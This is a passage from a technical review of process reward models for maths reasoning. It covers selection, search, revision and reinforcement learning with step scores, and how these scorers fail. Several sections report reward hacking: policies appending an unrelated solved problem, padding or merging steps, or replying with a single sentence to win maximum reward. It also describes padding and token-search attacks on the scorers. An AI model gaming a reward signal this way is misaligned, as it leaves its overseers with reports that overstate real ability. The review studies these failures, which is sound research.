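For the Qwen solver, the best PRMs beat the majority vote by 1.4 points, about a fifth of the gap between the vote and the ceiling. The gain is more than twice as large when measured against a single greedy answer. Most of SCAN's lead over the vote came from OlympiadBench, where it scored 47.7% against 43.0%. Both scored 87.3% on MATH.

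The Llama solver is weaker and left more room for improvement. SCAN gained 4.0 points over the vote and Skywork's PRM gained slightly more, each closing about a third of the gap to the ceiling. Both did better than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which is far better at finding errors, with an F1 of 73.5 on ProcessBench against 42.1 for Skywork's. A PRM's ProcessBench score is therefore a poor guide to how much it will help in selection. Ding and colleagues suggest that Monte Carlo labels, which record whether a solution is likely to reach the correct answer, suit best-of-N, while a judge's labels are better for locating mistakes.

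Combining step scores with voting helps some PRMs. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) tests implicit PRMs, which derive step scores from a model trained only on labels for whole responses. Two variants did worse than a plain majority vote when answers were selected by score alone, but better when the scores were used to weight the votes. For SCAN, Ding and colleagues recommend weighted voting and report that it averages 70.2% with the larger version, but the four scores in their table average 69.9%, slightly below the 70.1% without voting.

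Newer scorers have brought little further gain. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) reports best-of-N results on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, for six solvers from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Its PRM had the highest average over N from 8 to 128, but only slightly exceeded Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which dates from January 2025.

Outside maths, general PRMs can do worse than a majority vote. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) used three of them to choose among Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct's solutions to data-analysis tasks. ThinkPRM raised accuracy from 32.67% for a single attempt to 40.00% when it chose among 16, but none of the three beat the majority vote. The PRMs missed code that ran without an error message but produced the wrong result. They also penalised harmless exploration, such as guessing a column name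 and then correcting it.

Qiu and colleagues then built DataPRM, a 4-billion-parameter scorer that can run code to check a step and gives a separate grade to errors the solver can still correct. They report best-of-N improvements of 7.21% on ScienceAgentBench and 11.28% on DABStep, a data-analysis benchmark. The contrast with the general PRMs suggests that a scorer must be able to check the kind of step it grades.

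The best way to combine step scores also varies by task. For code, *FunPRM* (2026) describes averaging as the typical choice. In *ToolComp* (2025), a benchmark of questions that require several tools, taking the maximum score worked best by far, although it ignores all but the highest-scoring step. The best PRM on that benchmark chose a correct solution 42.65% of the time, compared with 23.89% for an outcome model.

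### Guiding a search over partial solutions

Best-of-N spends as much computation on a solution that fails at the first line as on one that succeeds. Guided search uses the PRM earlier. In the simplest version, which *KV-Rescue* (2026) calls stepwise best-of-N, the solver proposes several candidates for the next step, the PRM scores each one, and the system keeps the best:

*s*ₜ = the candidate *s* with the highest PRM(question, *s*₁ to *s*ₜ₋₁, *s*)

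In the bakery problem, the solver might propose 12 × 6 = 72, 12 × 6 = 62 and 12 − 5 = 7 as candidates for its next step. If the PRM scores these 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, the solver continues from 12 × 6 = 72, which is the right step.

This method never revisits a step, so if the PRM scores a wrong candidate highest even once, every later step builds on the mistake. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial solutions. With a beam width of 4 and four continuations of each partial solution, the PRM scores 16 candidates per round and the search keeps the best four. This requires generating and scoring more text.

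A PRM can also guide revision. Deng and colleagues, in their October 2026 work on mixture-of-experts models, let the solver finish, found the step with the lowest score and had the solver rewrite the solution from that step on. They repeated this until the answer stopped changing or they reached a maximum number of rounds. Their PRM, RoCo-PRM, learned its scores from the router of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

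They tested it on five solvers and six benchmarks: GSM8K and MATH500 for maths, HumanEval for code, MMLU for general knowledge, IFEval for following instructions and LogicBench for logic. The table gives averages over all six.

| Solver | Single answer (%) | Majority vote (%) | Revision guided by RoCo-PRM (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 34.4 | 35.3 | 39.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 46.7 | 48.5 | 51.2 |
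| Qwen1.5-MoE | 38.4 | 40.0 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 61.0 | not reported | 64.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 54.4 | not reported | 58.9 |

The gains over a single answer range from 3.3 to 5.2 points. The gains over a majority vote are about 3 to 4 points, but Deng and colleagues ran that baseline only for the three mixture-of-experts solvers. The PRM also helped on kinds of tasks it wasn't trained on. When the researchers left out the training data matching each of four benchmarks in turn, accuracy still rose by an average of 2.0 points.

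Picking the best step to rewrite from was difficult. On wrong solutions to three of the benchmarks, the team rewrote from every possible step several times to find the best place to start. The router's confidence score picked a best step 58.3% of the time, compared with 51.1% for random choice. Several steps probably often tie for best, which would explain why the random figure is high. The average chance of a successful rewrite was 14.0 points below the best possible with the router's score and 18.3 points below with random choice, so the score helps modestly.

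### When guidance fails on reasoning models

All five of those solvers date from 2024, and none is a reasoning model, the kind that now leads most benchmarks. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before answering, often checking and restarting their own work. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov et al., EACL 2026) tested whether a PRM helps them too.

The experiment used stepwise best-of-N with five candidates per step and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM as the scorer. The solvers were four standard maths models and three reasoning models. The table shows how many points guidance added to single-attempt accuracy.

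| Solver | OlympiadBench | MATH500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Standard** | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +6.4 | +2.8 | +1.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | +7.6 | +14.6 | +5.2 |
| NuminaMath-7B | +2.6 | +9.2 | +4.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | +7.8 | +12.0 | +8.5 |
| **Reasoning** | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | −2.6 | −1.2 | −4.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −0.9 | −2.0 | −0.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | +17.5 | −4.6 | −1.0 |

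The standard models improved in all 12 tests, by an average of 6.9 points. The reasoning models got worse in eight of nine. The exception is an increase from 24% to 41.5% for the DeepSeek model on OlympiadBench, the largest gain in the table. This result may be a misprint, because it contradicts the paper's claim that guidance consistently fails to help reasoning models and exceeds the 32% that the same model could reach if a perfect judge chose among four attempts. The average change for reasoning models is a loss of about 2 points without this entry and almost zero with it.

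The gains for standard models come partly from having more attempts, and the study has no majority-vote baseline to separate out that effect. Mathstral reached 54.6% on MATH500 with guidance, but four unguided attempts included a correct answer for 58% of problems, and a majority vote might have recovered some of those answers. The reasoning models' starting scores are also surprisingly low. The DeepSeek model solved 54% of MATH500 on a single attempt, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 66%, so something in the set-up may have held the reasoning models back.

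To explain the failure, Dontsov and colleagues first used linear probes, which are simple regressions, to predict the PRM's score from its internal activations. They took 12,000 steps from each solver and probed each of the PRM's 28 layers. On steps from standard models, the early layers predicted almost nothing, and the probes did best in the second half of the network. On steps from reasoning models, the probes already explained more than 60% of the variation in scores at the second layer.

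Early layers mostly carry simple information about the text, so the researchers concluded that the PRM was judging reasoning models by surface features. They then trained sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature can then be matched to the text that triggers it. At layer 15 they looked for features that were much more active on text from reasoning models, using this score:

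preference = activation on reasoning text / (activation on reasoning text + activation on standard text)

A feature that responds equally to both kinds of text scores 0.5. The team kept features that scored above 0.7 and checked them on pairs of models and datasets they had set aside. Of the 50 that passed, 10 responded to mathematical content, such as equations or words like "remainder". The other 40 responded to formatting, including spacing, punctuation and special characters.

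This is good evidence that the PRM detects the style of reasoning models, but weaker evidence that style causes the bad scores. The selection favoured features that separate the two kinds of text, and formatting is one of the most obvious differences between them. A more direct test would switch off the 40 formatting features and check whether the PRM then chose better steps, but the study doesn't report one.

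The cause is probably the long thinking format, not reinforcement learning itself. DeepSeekMath was also trained with reinforcement learning, but it doesn't write long chains of thought, and guidance helped it on all three benchmarks. If the format is the cause, a PRM trained on long chains of thought might work. The study tested only one PRM, which was trained on ordinary worked solutions.

Some newer scorers do learn from reasoning traces. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) trains a generative PRM to label each step and then predict whether the final answer is right. The reward depends only on that last prediction, but training reinforces the whole response, including the step labels. Trained on 3,200 traces without human step labels, the 4-billion-parameter model performed strongly on ProcessBench. This result is encouraging,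 but it doesn't show that the model can guide reasoning models, because Qwen2.5-Math-PRM also does well on ProcessBench and failed to guide them.

### Rewarding the policy during reinforcement learning

The third use of step scores is to train the policy. The policy generates solutions, the PRM scores each step, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring steps more likely. This is meant to assign credit more precisely than an outcome reward can.

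GRPO with an outcome reward shows what there is to improve. It turns each solution's reward *r* into an advantage, which sets how strongly training encourages or discourages that solution:

*A* = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

In the earlier example, with six of eight attempts right, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct solution gets an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. Every token in a solution shares the same advantage, so if a wrong solution starts correctly with 12 × 6 = 72 and then fails at the subtraction, training discourages both steps equally.

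A PRM can reward each step separately. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives one common form, where *qₜ* is the PRM's probability that step *t* is correct:

*rₜ* = ln *qₜ*

When a step's reward is the natural logarithm of its probability, a step with a probability of 0.95 gets a penalty of 0.05 and one with 0.40 gets a penalty of 0.92, so most of the penalty falls on the doubtful step. The rewards for a whole solution add up to the logarithm of the product of its step scores, so they share the product's bias against long solutions.

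In an early example described by Zheng and colleagues, *Math-Shepherd*'s scorer supplied step rewards for PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. Later methods tie step rewards more closely to outcomes, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes two of them. PRIME learns its step rewards from outcome labels and keeps updating the scorer on the policy's latest solutions. Posterior GRPO, a method for code, rewards good reasoning only when the finished program is correct, so a policy can't earn reward for steps that look good but don't produce a correct program.

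Step rewards can work better than outcome rewards alone. Qiu and colleagues used DataPRM in reinforcement learning and reached 78.73% on DABench and 64.84% on TableBench, higher than similar training with only outcome rewards. Both benchmarks test data analysis, where a program can run without errors and still be wrong.

### Why DeepSeek chose outcome rewards

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek gives the clearest first-hand explanation for avoiding PRMs in large-scale training. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its researchers trained R1-Zero on maths, code and logic with GRPO and two rule-based rewards, one for a correct answer and one for the required format. They wrote that they avoided learned reward models of any kind for these tasks because such models were open to reward hacking, where the policy learns to score well without reasoning better. Retraining the reward models would also take a lot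 of computation and complicate the process.

DeepSeek had tried PRMs early in the project. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, the team found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) reports that a PRM was good at choosing the best of several responses, but that its advantage did not justify the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

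R1-Zero was trained without step rewards, and its accuracy on AIME 2024, a US maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. A majority vote raised it to 86.7%. This shows that a model can learn to reason well from outcome rewards alone, but not that step rewards would have done worse. Other laboratories also rely on outcome rewards, though not necessarily for the same reasons as DeepSeek.

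DeepSeek's choice also depended on having answers that a program could check. For general requests, which a program cannot check, the team used learned reward models to train the later R1 model. It used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training on them risked reward hacking.

### Distractors in these benchmarks

GSM8K, MATH, College Math, OlympiadBench and MinervaMath contain no deliberately added distractors, meaning irrelevant information in the question, and neither do the code, instruction and logic tests that Deng and colleagues used. Test designers also call the wrong options in multiple-choice tests such as MMLU "distractors", but these are rival answers.

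The data-analysis tasks probably come closest to testing distractor sensitivity, since the solver has to find the relevant columns in a set of files. But they have no matching version without the irrelevant data, so they can't be used to measure it. The gains reported here are in clean accuracy.

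## What process reward models fail to check

To catch the blue-tray subtraction, a PRM must check each step against the question. Gains on problems without distractors can't show whether it does. Several teams have gathered indirect evidence about what PRMs check by altering the question or the solution and measuring how much the scores change.

### Deleting the question

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) scored solutions from ProcessBench with and without the question. On a scale from 0 to 1, deleting the question lowered the mean score by only 0.07 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and 0.20 for Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B. The Qwen PRM's scores could have fallen much further. Another change lowered them by 0.85 on average, so if both tests used similar solutions, their mean started at about 0.85 or higher.

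Lower scores do no harm if the best solution still ranks first. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, using best-of-N selection on MATH500, GSM8K, OlympiadBench and MinervaMath. Skywork's 7B PRM chose among 16 solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and a PRM based on Llama 3.1 8B chose among 8 solutions from a much weaker 1B Llama 3.2 model. The table gives average accuracy.

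| What the PRM received | Qwen solver (%) | Llama solver (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| No PRM, one answer | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Solution and its question | 67.4 | 33.0 |
| Solution only | 67.2 | 31.1 |
| Solution and another problem's question | 64.5 | 23.2 |

(Xu and colleagues print 64.7 for the Qwen solver with another problem's question, but their four benchmark scores average 64.5.)

With the Qwen solver, selection added 3 points, and deleting the question reduced that gain by only 0.2 points. With the Llama solver, deleting the question reduced the 8.2-point gain by 1.9 points, so the question made some difference there. Substituting a wrong question eliminated the gain for both solvers. This shows that the PRMs process the question, but they can usually choose well without it.

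One reason is that a written solution tends to restate the facts it uses. A reader can guess most of the bakery question from "12 trays hold 6 rolls each, so there are 72 rolls". Also, when a problem contains only the facts it needs, candidate solutions seldom disagree about which facts to use. The small loss may therefore be due as much to the problems as to the PRMs.

*What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?* (2024) hid the words of the solution instead. Its scorers guided Llama-3-8B-Instruct by choosing among five candidates for each step. On GSM8K, guidance raised accuracy from 78.5% to 86.2% when the scorer received words and equations, and to 85.8% when it received only equations. On MATH, the scorer without words did slightly better, at 39.6% against 38.6%. A scorer that received only the newest equation reached 82.1% on GSM8K, about half the gain. The way the equations fit together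 seems to matter much more than the explanations between them, where a solver would give its reason for subtracting the blue trays.

### Changing the question or the solution

Tiwari and colleagues used GPT-4o to make other changes to the questions and solutions. A good PRM should ignore the changes that affected only the wording, but heavily penalise those that broke the link between question and solution or added an unfounded assumption.

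| Change | Qwen PRM, mean change | Skywork PRM, mean change |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make the solution wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Delete the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Substitute an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Add a false assumption to a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |

Both PRMs passed the wording tests, but the Qwen PRM penalised a solution far more when the numbers in its question were changed than when the question was replaced with an unrelated one. This suggests that it checks whether the figures match without checking whether the solution answers the question. The unrelated question should have drawn the larger penalty, since a solution that works out how far Jeff walks to his job is closer to answering a question about Jeff with different distances than a question about the length of a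 rope.

However, the results for unrelated questions are unreliable, because the paper's main text and appendix disagree. In the main text, Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork's PRM reliably penalises a mismatched question, with most drops near 0.8, while the Qwen PRM barely penalises it. Their appendix table, used here, shows a larger average drop for the Qwen PRM. Both put the Qwen PRM's drop well below 0.85, so the pattern for that model holds either way, but they support opposite conclusions about Skywork's PRM.

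Skywork's small penalty for false assumptions may also be less of a failure than it seems. In one example, GPT-4o added "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" to a step and left the rest of the solution unchanged. Skywork's PRM estimates the chance of success, and Tiwari and colleagues used its score for the last step. If the solution still reaches the right answer, there is little reason for that score to drop. The Qwen PRM looks for the first error, and the team used its lowest step score, so one bad assumption is enough to lower the whole solution's score.

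The Qwen PRM responds to more than fluency. Its score collapses when the numbers in the question are changed, even though the solution is exactly as fluent as before. The plain-language summary of *Reward Under Attack* for the ICML 2026 conference therefore goes too far, at least for this model, in describing current PRMs as "more like fluency detectors than genuine reasoning checkers". Xu and colleagues' word, "consistency", fits the evidence better.

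### Why a distractor could slip through

None of these experiments added a distractor, so their relevance to the blue trays is an inference. A PRM that hardly uses the question can't work out which facts the answer requires. The results strongly show only one use of the question, matching the solution's figures to those in the question, and this doesn't help with a distractor. The 5 in 12 − 5 = 7 is in the question, as are the 12, the 6 and the 40. The distracted solution calculates correctly with these figures, so it would pass a check of both its figures and its arithmetic.

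A serious objection to this argument is that the question adds little information when a solution is correct and the problem contains nothing irrelevant, so even a perfect PRM would do almost as well without it. A PRM might still use the question in the rare cases where nothing else reveals the mistake, but experiments on ordinary maths problems include too few of those cases to show whether it does.

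An easy, direct test would be to score the solution 12 − 5 = 7, 7 × 6 = 42, 42 − 40 = 2 with two different questions. The first is the original. The second says that the 40 rolls sold all came from the trays that aren't blue, and asks how many rolls are left on those trays. The solution is wrong for the first question and right for the second, although the numbers are identical. A PRM that gives it about the same score both times isn't judging relevance.

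*What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?*, by Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025), may be the closest published test. They hired experts in mathematics teaching to label the steps of 100 solutions to GSM8K problems and 100 to MATH problems. The experts labeled a step relevant if it was grounded in the question and addressed a necessary part of the solution. Separately, they labeled a step coherent if it followed logically from earlier ones. The datasets already had labels for correctness.

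Relevance helped predict whether a solution reached the right answer, even when some of its steps were invalid. Among the GSM8K solutions with at least one invalid step, those whose steps were all relevant and coherent reached the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 24% for the rest.

Do and colleagues then asked seven language models, from Phi-3.5-mini to GPT-4o, to grade the relevance and correctness of each step, given the question and the steps before it. They measured agreement with the human labels by macro-F1, which gives good and bad steps equal weight. The seven models averaged 0.68 for relevance and 0.73 for correctness on GSM8K, and 0.67 and 0.76 on MATH. Relevance was harder to judge than correctness for every model on MATH and for all but one on GSM8K.

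These models were instructed to judge relevance, so a PRM trained only on labels for correctness or success would probably do worse. The problems also contained no added distractors. Yang and colleagues came closer to the blue trays example by training a PRM for their own distractor benchmark. A parser located the first mistake in each solution, and the team labelled that step and every later one as negative. If the parser counts a needless quantity as a mistake, these labels can teach a PRM about relevance, which ordinary labels leave out.

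### Redundant steps

If a solver notes that seven trays are not blue but still calculates 12 × 6 = 72, the note is merely redundant. In *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) tested PRMs on nine abilities, including detecting such steps. They had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K to introduce particular flaws. For the last category, which covers problems with several valid solutions, they collected correct alternatives from another model. The benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels.

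PRMBench's main measure, PRMScore, combines the F1 scores for good and bad steps. Random guessing scores 50. Three volunteers also labelled a sample of 450 problems to give a human score.

| What the PRM must handle | Qwen PRM, 7B | Qwen PRM, 72B | ReasonEval-7B | Humans |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Redundant steps | 49.0 | 50.4 | 61.0 | 80.2 |
| Circular reasoning | 55.1 | 58.8 | 50.1 | 81.7 |
| Claims that contradict known facts | 71.8 | 73.7 | 62.1 | 84.8 |
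| Steps that contradict each other | 67.3 | 71.1 | 65.9 | 85.0 |
| Rules borrowed from the wrong domain | 66.3 | 72.2 | 61.5 | 81.3 |
| Confidently stated errors | 78.5 | 78.6 | 66.0 | 86.1 |
| Missing conditions | 57.6 | 60.3 | 55.7 | 81.6 |
| Subtly altered statements | 69.1 | 71.2 | 58.0 | 82.1 |
| Several valid solutions | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.5 | 96.2 |
| **Overall** | **65.5** | **68.2** | **60.1** | **83.8** |

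The two Qwen PRMs did no better than chance at detecting redundant steps, and making the model ten times larger hardly helped. Both were far better at detecting false claims. After redundancy and circular reasoning, they were weakest at detecting missing conditions, where a solver overlooks something the argument depends on. Their high scores on problems with several valid solutions mean little, because a PRM that accepts every step would also score well there.

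Most PRMs learn from labels that mark whether a step is correct, not whether it is redundant. A redundant step is correct, so these PRMs should accept it, which explains the low score on Song and colleagues' redundancy test. ReasonEval-7B, whose developers also set out to grade redundancy, did best of the specialised PRMs on these steps despite a lower overall score.

The gap between detecting errors and detecting redundant steps is wider outside maths. Of 13 PRMs tested on a biology version of the benchmark, the larger Qwen PRM had the highest overall score (73.7) but the lowest score on redundant steps (42.8). ReasonEval-7B scored 74.5 on those steps. Getting better at detecting errors evidently doesn't make a PRM better at detecting redundant steps, but a suitable training target seems to help.

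Many PRMs also tend to accept steps, whether good or bad. ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% of the good steps but rejected only 21.2% of the bad ones. A PRM from RLHFlow, an open-source project, accepted 95.0% of the good steps and rejected 13.0% of the bad ones. GPT-4o, used as a judge, was more balanced, accepting 82.9% of the good steps and rejecting 58.2% of the bad ones. A PRM with this bias will accept most distracted steps, regardless of how it interprets the question.

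None of this hurt the PRMs much in best-of-8 selection. Math-Shepherd's PRM scored only 47.0 on PRMBench, but 74.3% of the solutions it selected were correct, slightly more than the 73.4% for the 7B Qwen PRM. All seven PRMs that Song and colleagues compared in detail were within 2.4 points of each other on selection. Selection on ordinary problems therefore reveals little about how well a PRM checks steps, since a PRM can do well at it while accepting many bad ones.

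### Padding a solution

If a PRM gives high scores to redundant steps, a solver may be able to raise its total by adding more of them. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, worked out when this succeeds. Suppose a solution has *k* steps with a mean score of *r̄*, and someone inserts *m* steps with a mean score of *r̄*ᵢₙₛ. If the original steps keep their scores, the new mean is

(*k* *r̄* + *m* *r̄*ᵢₙₛ) / (*k* + *m*)

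Subtracting the old mean, *r̄*, gives the change:

change = *m* / (*k* + *m*) × (*r̄*ᵢₙₛ − *r̄*)

Padding a solution with extra steps raises its mean step score whenever the added steps score above the original mean. For example, a doubtful four-step solution might have a mean of 0.6. Adding two restatements that each score 0.9 raises the mean to (4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.9) / 6 = 0.7 without making the solution any more correct.

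Shihab and colleagues tested how real PRMs respond to three kinds of edits meant to leave a solution's final answer unchanged. They used 4,687 solutions to problems from MATH500, GSM8K and PRMBench, and had deliberately introduced an error into about half of the solutions. The edits inserted restatements such as "To summarise the progress so far", reordered steps that didn't depend on each other, or added phrases such as "Clearly" and "By definition".

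They measured the correlation between the scores and correctness, and how many solutions gained more than 10% in score. A positive value for the fall in the table means the scores became less informative.

| PRM | Original correlation | Fall after padding | Fall after reordering | Solutions gaining >10% from padding | Solutions gaining >10% from reordering |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 22.4% | 32.8% |
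| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 47.6% | 21.5% |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 11.8% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 38.8% | 15.1% |

Padding raised the Qwen PRM's scores for nearly half the solutions. It slightly lowered Math-Shepherd's average score, by 0.027, because that PRM scored restatements lower than the original steps. Math-Shepherd's scores still became less correlated with correctness, since padding raised some and lowered others for reasons unrelated to correctness. RLHFlow's PRM looks robust only because its scores had almost no connection with correctness even without padding. Confident phrases had little effect on any of the five PRMs, lowering the correlation by at most 0.020.

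Two features of the experiment probably exaggerate the problem. Shihab and colleagues used the mean step score for every PRM, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that the product or the minimum worked better for PRMs like Qwen's. Extra steps can't raise the product or the minimum if the original steps keep their scores. Reordering can also make a solution invalid. Annotators checked a sample of 500 altered solutions and judged 11.3% of the reordered ones invalid. The team removed the invalid solutions it found, but some of the solutions that nobody checked by hand probably contain broken arguments, and a PRM should score these lower.

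Simple defences caught few of the altered solutions. The best one used the lower of the PRM's score and a separate language model's judgement. For Math-Shepherd, it flagged 19% of padded solutions and 34% of reordered ones, and wrongly flagged 5% to 6% of unaltered ones.

### When a policy trains on the scores

Shihab and colleagues chose their alterations by hand, but reinforcement learning can lead a policy to exploit a PRM's weaknesses without anyone looking for them. This is the reward hacking that DeepSeek's researchers were worried about.

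A PRM can fail to check whether a solution answers the question asked. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on scores from a generative PRM that judged each step and then the whole solution. At first they did not restrict the format of the answers, and the policy began to append an unrelated problem, with its solution, to its own attempt. The PRM graded the appended problem and gave a perfect score of 1.0, while accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero.

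The policy also learned to pad its solutions with extra steps. In one version of the reward, 40% came from the share of steps that the PRM marked correct and 60% from its verdict. A failed solution with two correct steps out of four would get 0.4 × 2/4 = 0.20. If the policy splits the two correct steps into ten smaller ones, 10 of the 12 steps are correct and the reward rises to 0.33. When another version divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the policy put its whole solution into a single step. Both tricks exploit how the reward formulas count steps, so even a PRM that made no errors would not prevent them.

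Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, using PRM scores as the only reward. With Skywork's 1.5B PRM, the mean reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never got above 4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy dropped to zero. The policy had learned to reply with a single sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

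The low accuracy is weaker evidence than the rise in reward, because AIME problems are so hard for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that its accuracy would probably have stayed near zero with any reward. Skywork's score is supposed to estimate the chance of success, and by the end it was at least 20 times too high. The Qwen PRM arguably worked as intended, since the one-sentence reply contains no mistake. The error there was using a detector of mistakes as the whole reward, without requiring an answer.

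Tiwari and colleagues tested what the policy had learned from Skywork's PRM by having its solutions to AIME 2025 problems rephrased without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the policy's average score on these problems from 0.246 to 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rephrasing the trained policy's solutions lowered the average to 0.472, a loss of 0.169. They therefore attribute 43% of the gain (0.169/0.395) to style.

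That share is only a rough estimate, because rephrasing can affect a score for reasons unrelated to what the policy learned. The remaining 57% includes anything that survives rewording, such as an elaborate but mistaken argument, so it doesn't measure better reasoning either. In a separate attack, the team searched directly for token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. This worked well against the smallest PRM but poorly against the two larger ones.

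Training on PRM scores can avoid this outcome. Rahman and colleagues required a strict format, with one answer section, one final answer and nothing after it, and used only the PRM's final verdict as the reward. Their policy averaged 47.4% on six maths benchmarks, up from 34.5% before reinforcement learning. The same policy trained with a check against the known answers reached 43.9%. The lead over the answer check is modest, and on each of the two AIME exams it is a single problem out of 30. Still, the PRM was trained without human labels or known answers, so even matching the answer check would have been a good result.

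Several things may explain why this run succeeded where Tiwari and colleagues' runs failed. The policy was larger and already solved about a third of the problems, so the PRM had correct solutions to reward. The policy also trained on 17,000 problems of mixed difficulty instead of one year's AIME. The PRM was larger too, and wrote out its reasons before each judgement. The format rules would also have rejected a reply with no answer. But each rule blocks only one trick, and no format rule can stop a policy from subtracting the blue trays.

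## Fine-tuning on a fixed set of distractor examples

Adversarial fine-tuning addresses the blue-tray mistake directly by training the solver on solutions that ignore the distractor. The simplest version prepares all the distractors before training starts.

### The worst allowed distractor

In its full form, the method looks for the weights that do best against the worst distractor the rules allow:

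min over *θ* of E [ max over *d* in *D* of *L*(*θ*; *x* + *d*, *y*) ]

*θ* stands for the model's weights, *x* for a problem, *y* for the right response and *D* for the set of allowed distractors. The loss *L* is high when the model gives *y* a low probability, and E is the average over training problems. The inner maximum finds the distractor that raises the current model's loss most on each problem, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. The updated model may be vulnerable to different distractors, so the search has to be repeated.

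Suppose the solver answers the bakery problem correctly 90% of the time when the added sentence is about the cousin's shoe size, but only 10% of the time when it is about the blue trays. If the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of a correct answer, it is 0.11 for the shoe size and 2.30 for the blue trays, so the inner maximum is the loss for the blue trays.

The set *D* must exclude anything that changes the answer. For example, adding "the baker drops five of the trays" to the problem would change the right answer to 2, so training the model to still answer 32 would teach it to ignore information that matters.

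Searching all possible sentences for the worst one is impractical. A fixed dataset replaces the search with *N* distractors chosen in advance, one per problem, and minimises the average loss:

min over *θ* of (1/*N*) Σ *L*(*θ*; *xᵢ* + *dᵢ*, *yᵢ*)

A model can have a low average loss and still do badly on one kind of distractor. If that kind makes up a share *q* of the examples and the average loss is *ℓ*, the loss on that kind can be as high as *ℓ*/*q*. For example, if the average loss is 0.05 and blue-tray problems make up 2% of the data, their loss could be as high as 2.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 8% for the right response. The average puts no limit on the loss for kinds of distractor that are missing from the data.

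Keeping only the examples that models get wrong brings the average closer to the maximum. But researchers choose those examples by testing models beforehand, and the model in training may make different mistakes. Other methods keep generating new distractors as the model changes.

### Early results on word problems

In *Cutting Through the Noise*, Anantheswaran and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three small models on school maths problems with irrelevant numbers added. There were 1,313 simple training problems, which need one operation, and 613 complex ones, which need several. GPT-4 wrote the solutions, and in those for the altered problems it also pointed out the irrelevant numbers.

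Under the rules for adding numbers, a new number could not derive from an existing one, share its unit or add information about it. "Each tray weighs two kilos" would be allowed, but "five of the trays are blue" would not, because it counts trays. The rules were therefore meant to exclude the kind of distractor that is probably hardest to ignore. The language model that added the numbers did not always follow them. In a sample of 310 altered problems, the graders found that 6% had a different answer from the original and 18% revealed part of the solution. The team then removed the worst examples.

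The table averages the results for Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B.

| Training problems | Simple, clean (%) | Simple, distractors (%) | Complex, clean (%) | Complex, distractors (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Without distractors | 57.1 | 47.0 | 25.9 | 21.4 |
| With distractors | 56.7 | 54.1 | 27.7 | 28.5 |
| Both sets combined | 56.9 | 48.8 | 25.0 | 21.5 |

Training with distractors added 7.1 points on both sets of altered problems and hardly changed accuracy on the unaltered problems. The paper reports 8.19 for the simple set, which is almost exactly the gain for Llama 2 7B alone. The test sets have only 60 and 73 problems, so a gain of 7 points means four or five more problems solved.

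Combining the two training sets removed most of the gain, which is odd because the combined set includes the distractor examples. The drop may be noise. Or the distractor examples may have taught the model to separate relevant numbers from irrelevant ones before calculating, and the ordinary solutions may have weakened that habit.

Fine-tuning on data that was not designed to include distractors can also affect a model's sensitivity to them. In *Skywork-Math*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on 2.5 million synthetic maths examples of this kind, then tested them on GSM8K problems with one to five distractors added. Their version of Mistral 7B scored 83.2% with one distractor and 67.0% with five. When the same base model was trained on the 395,000 examples in MetaMathQA, its score fell from 70.1% to 38.5%. GPT-4-Turbo's score fell less, from 95.3% to 85.4%.

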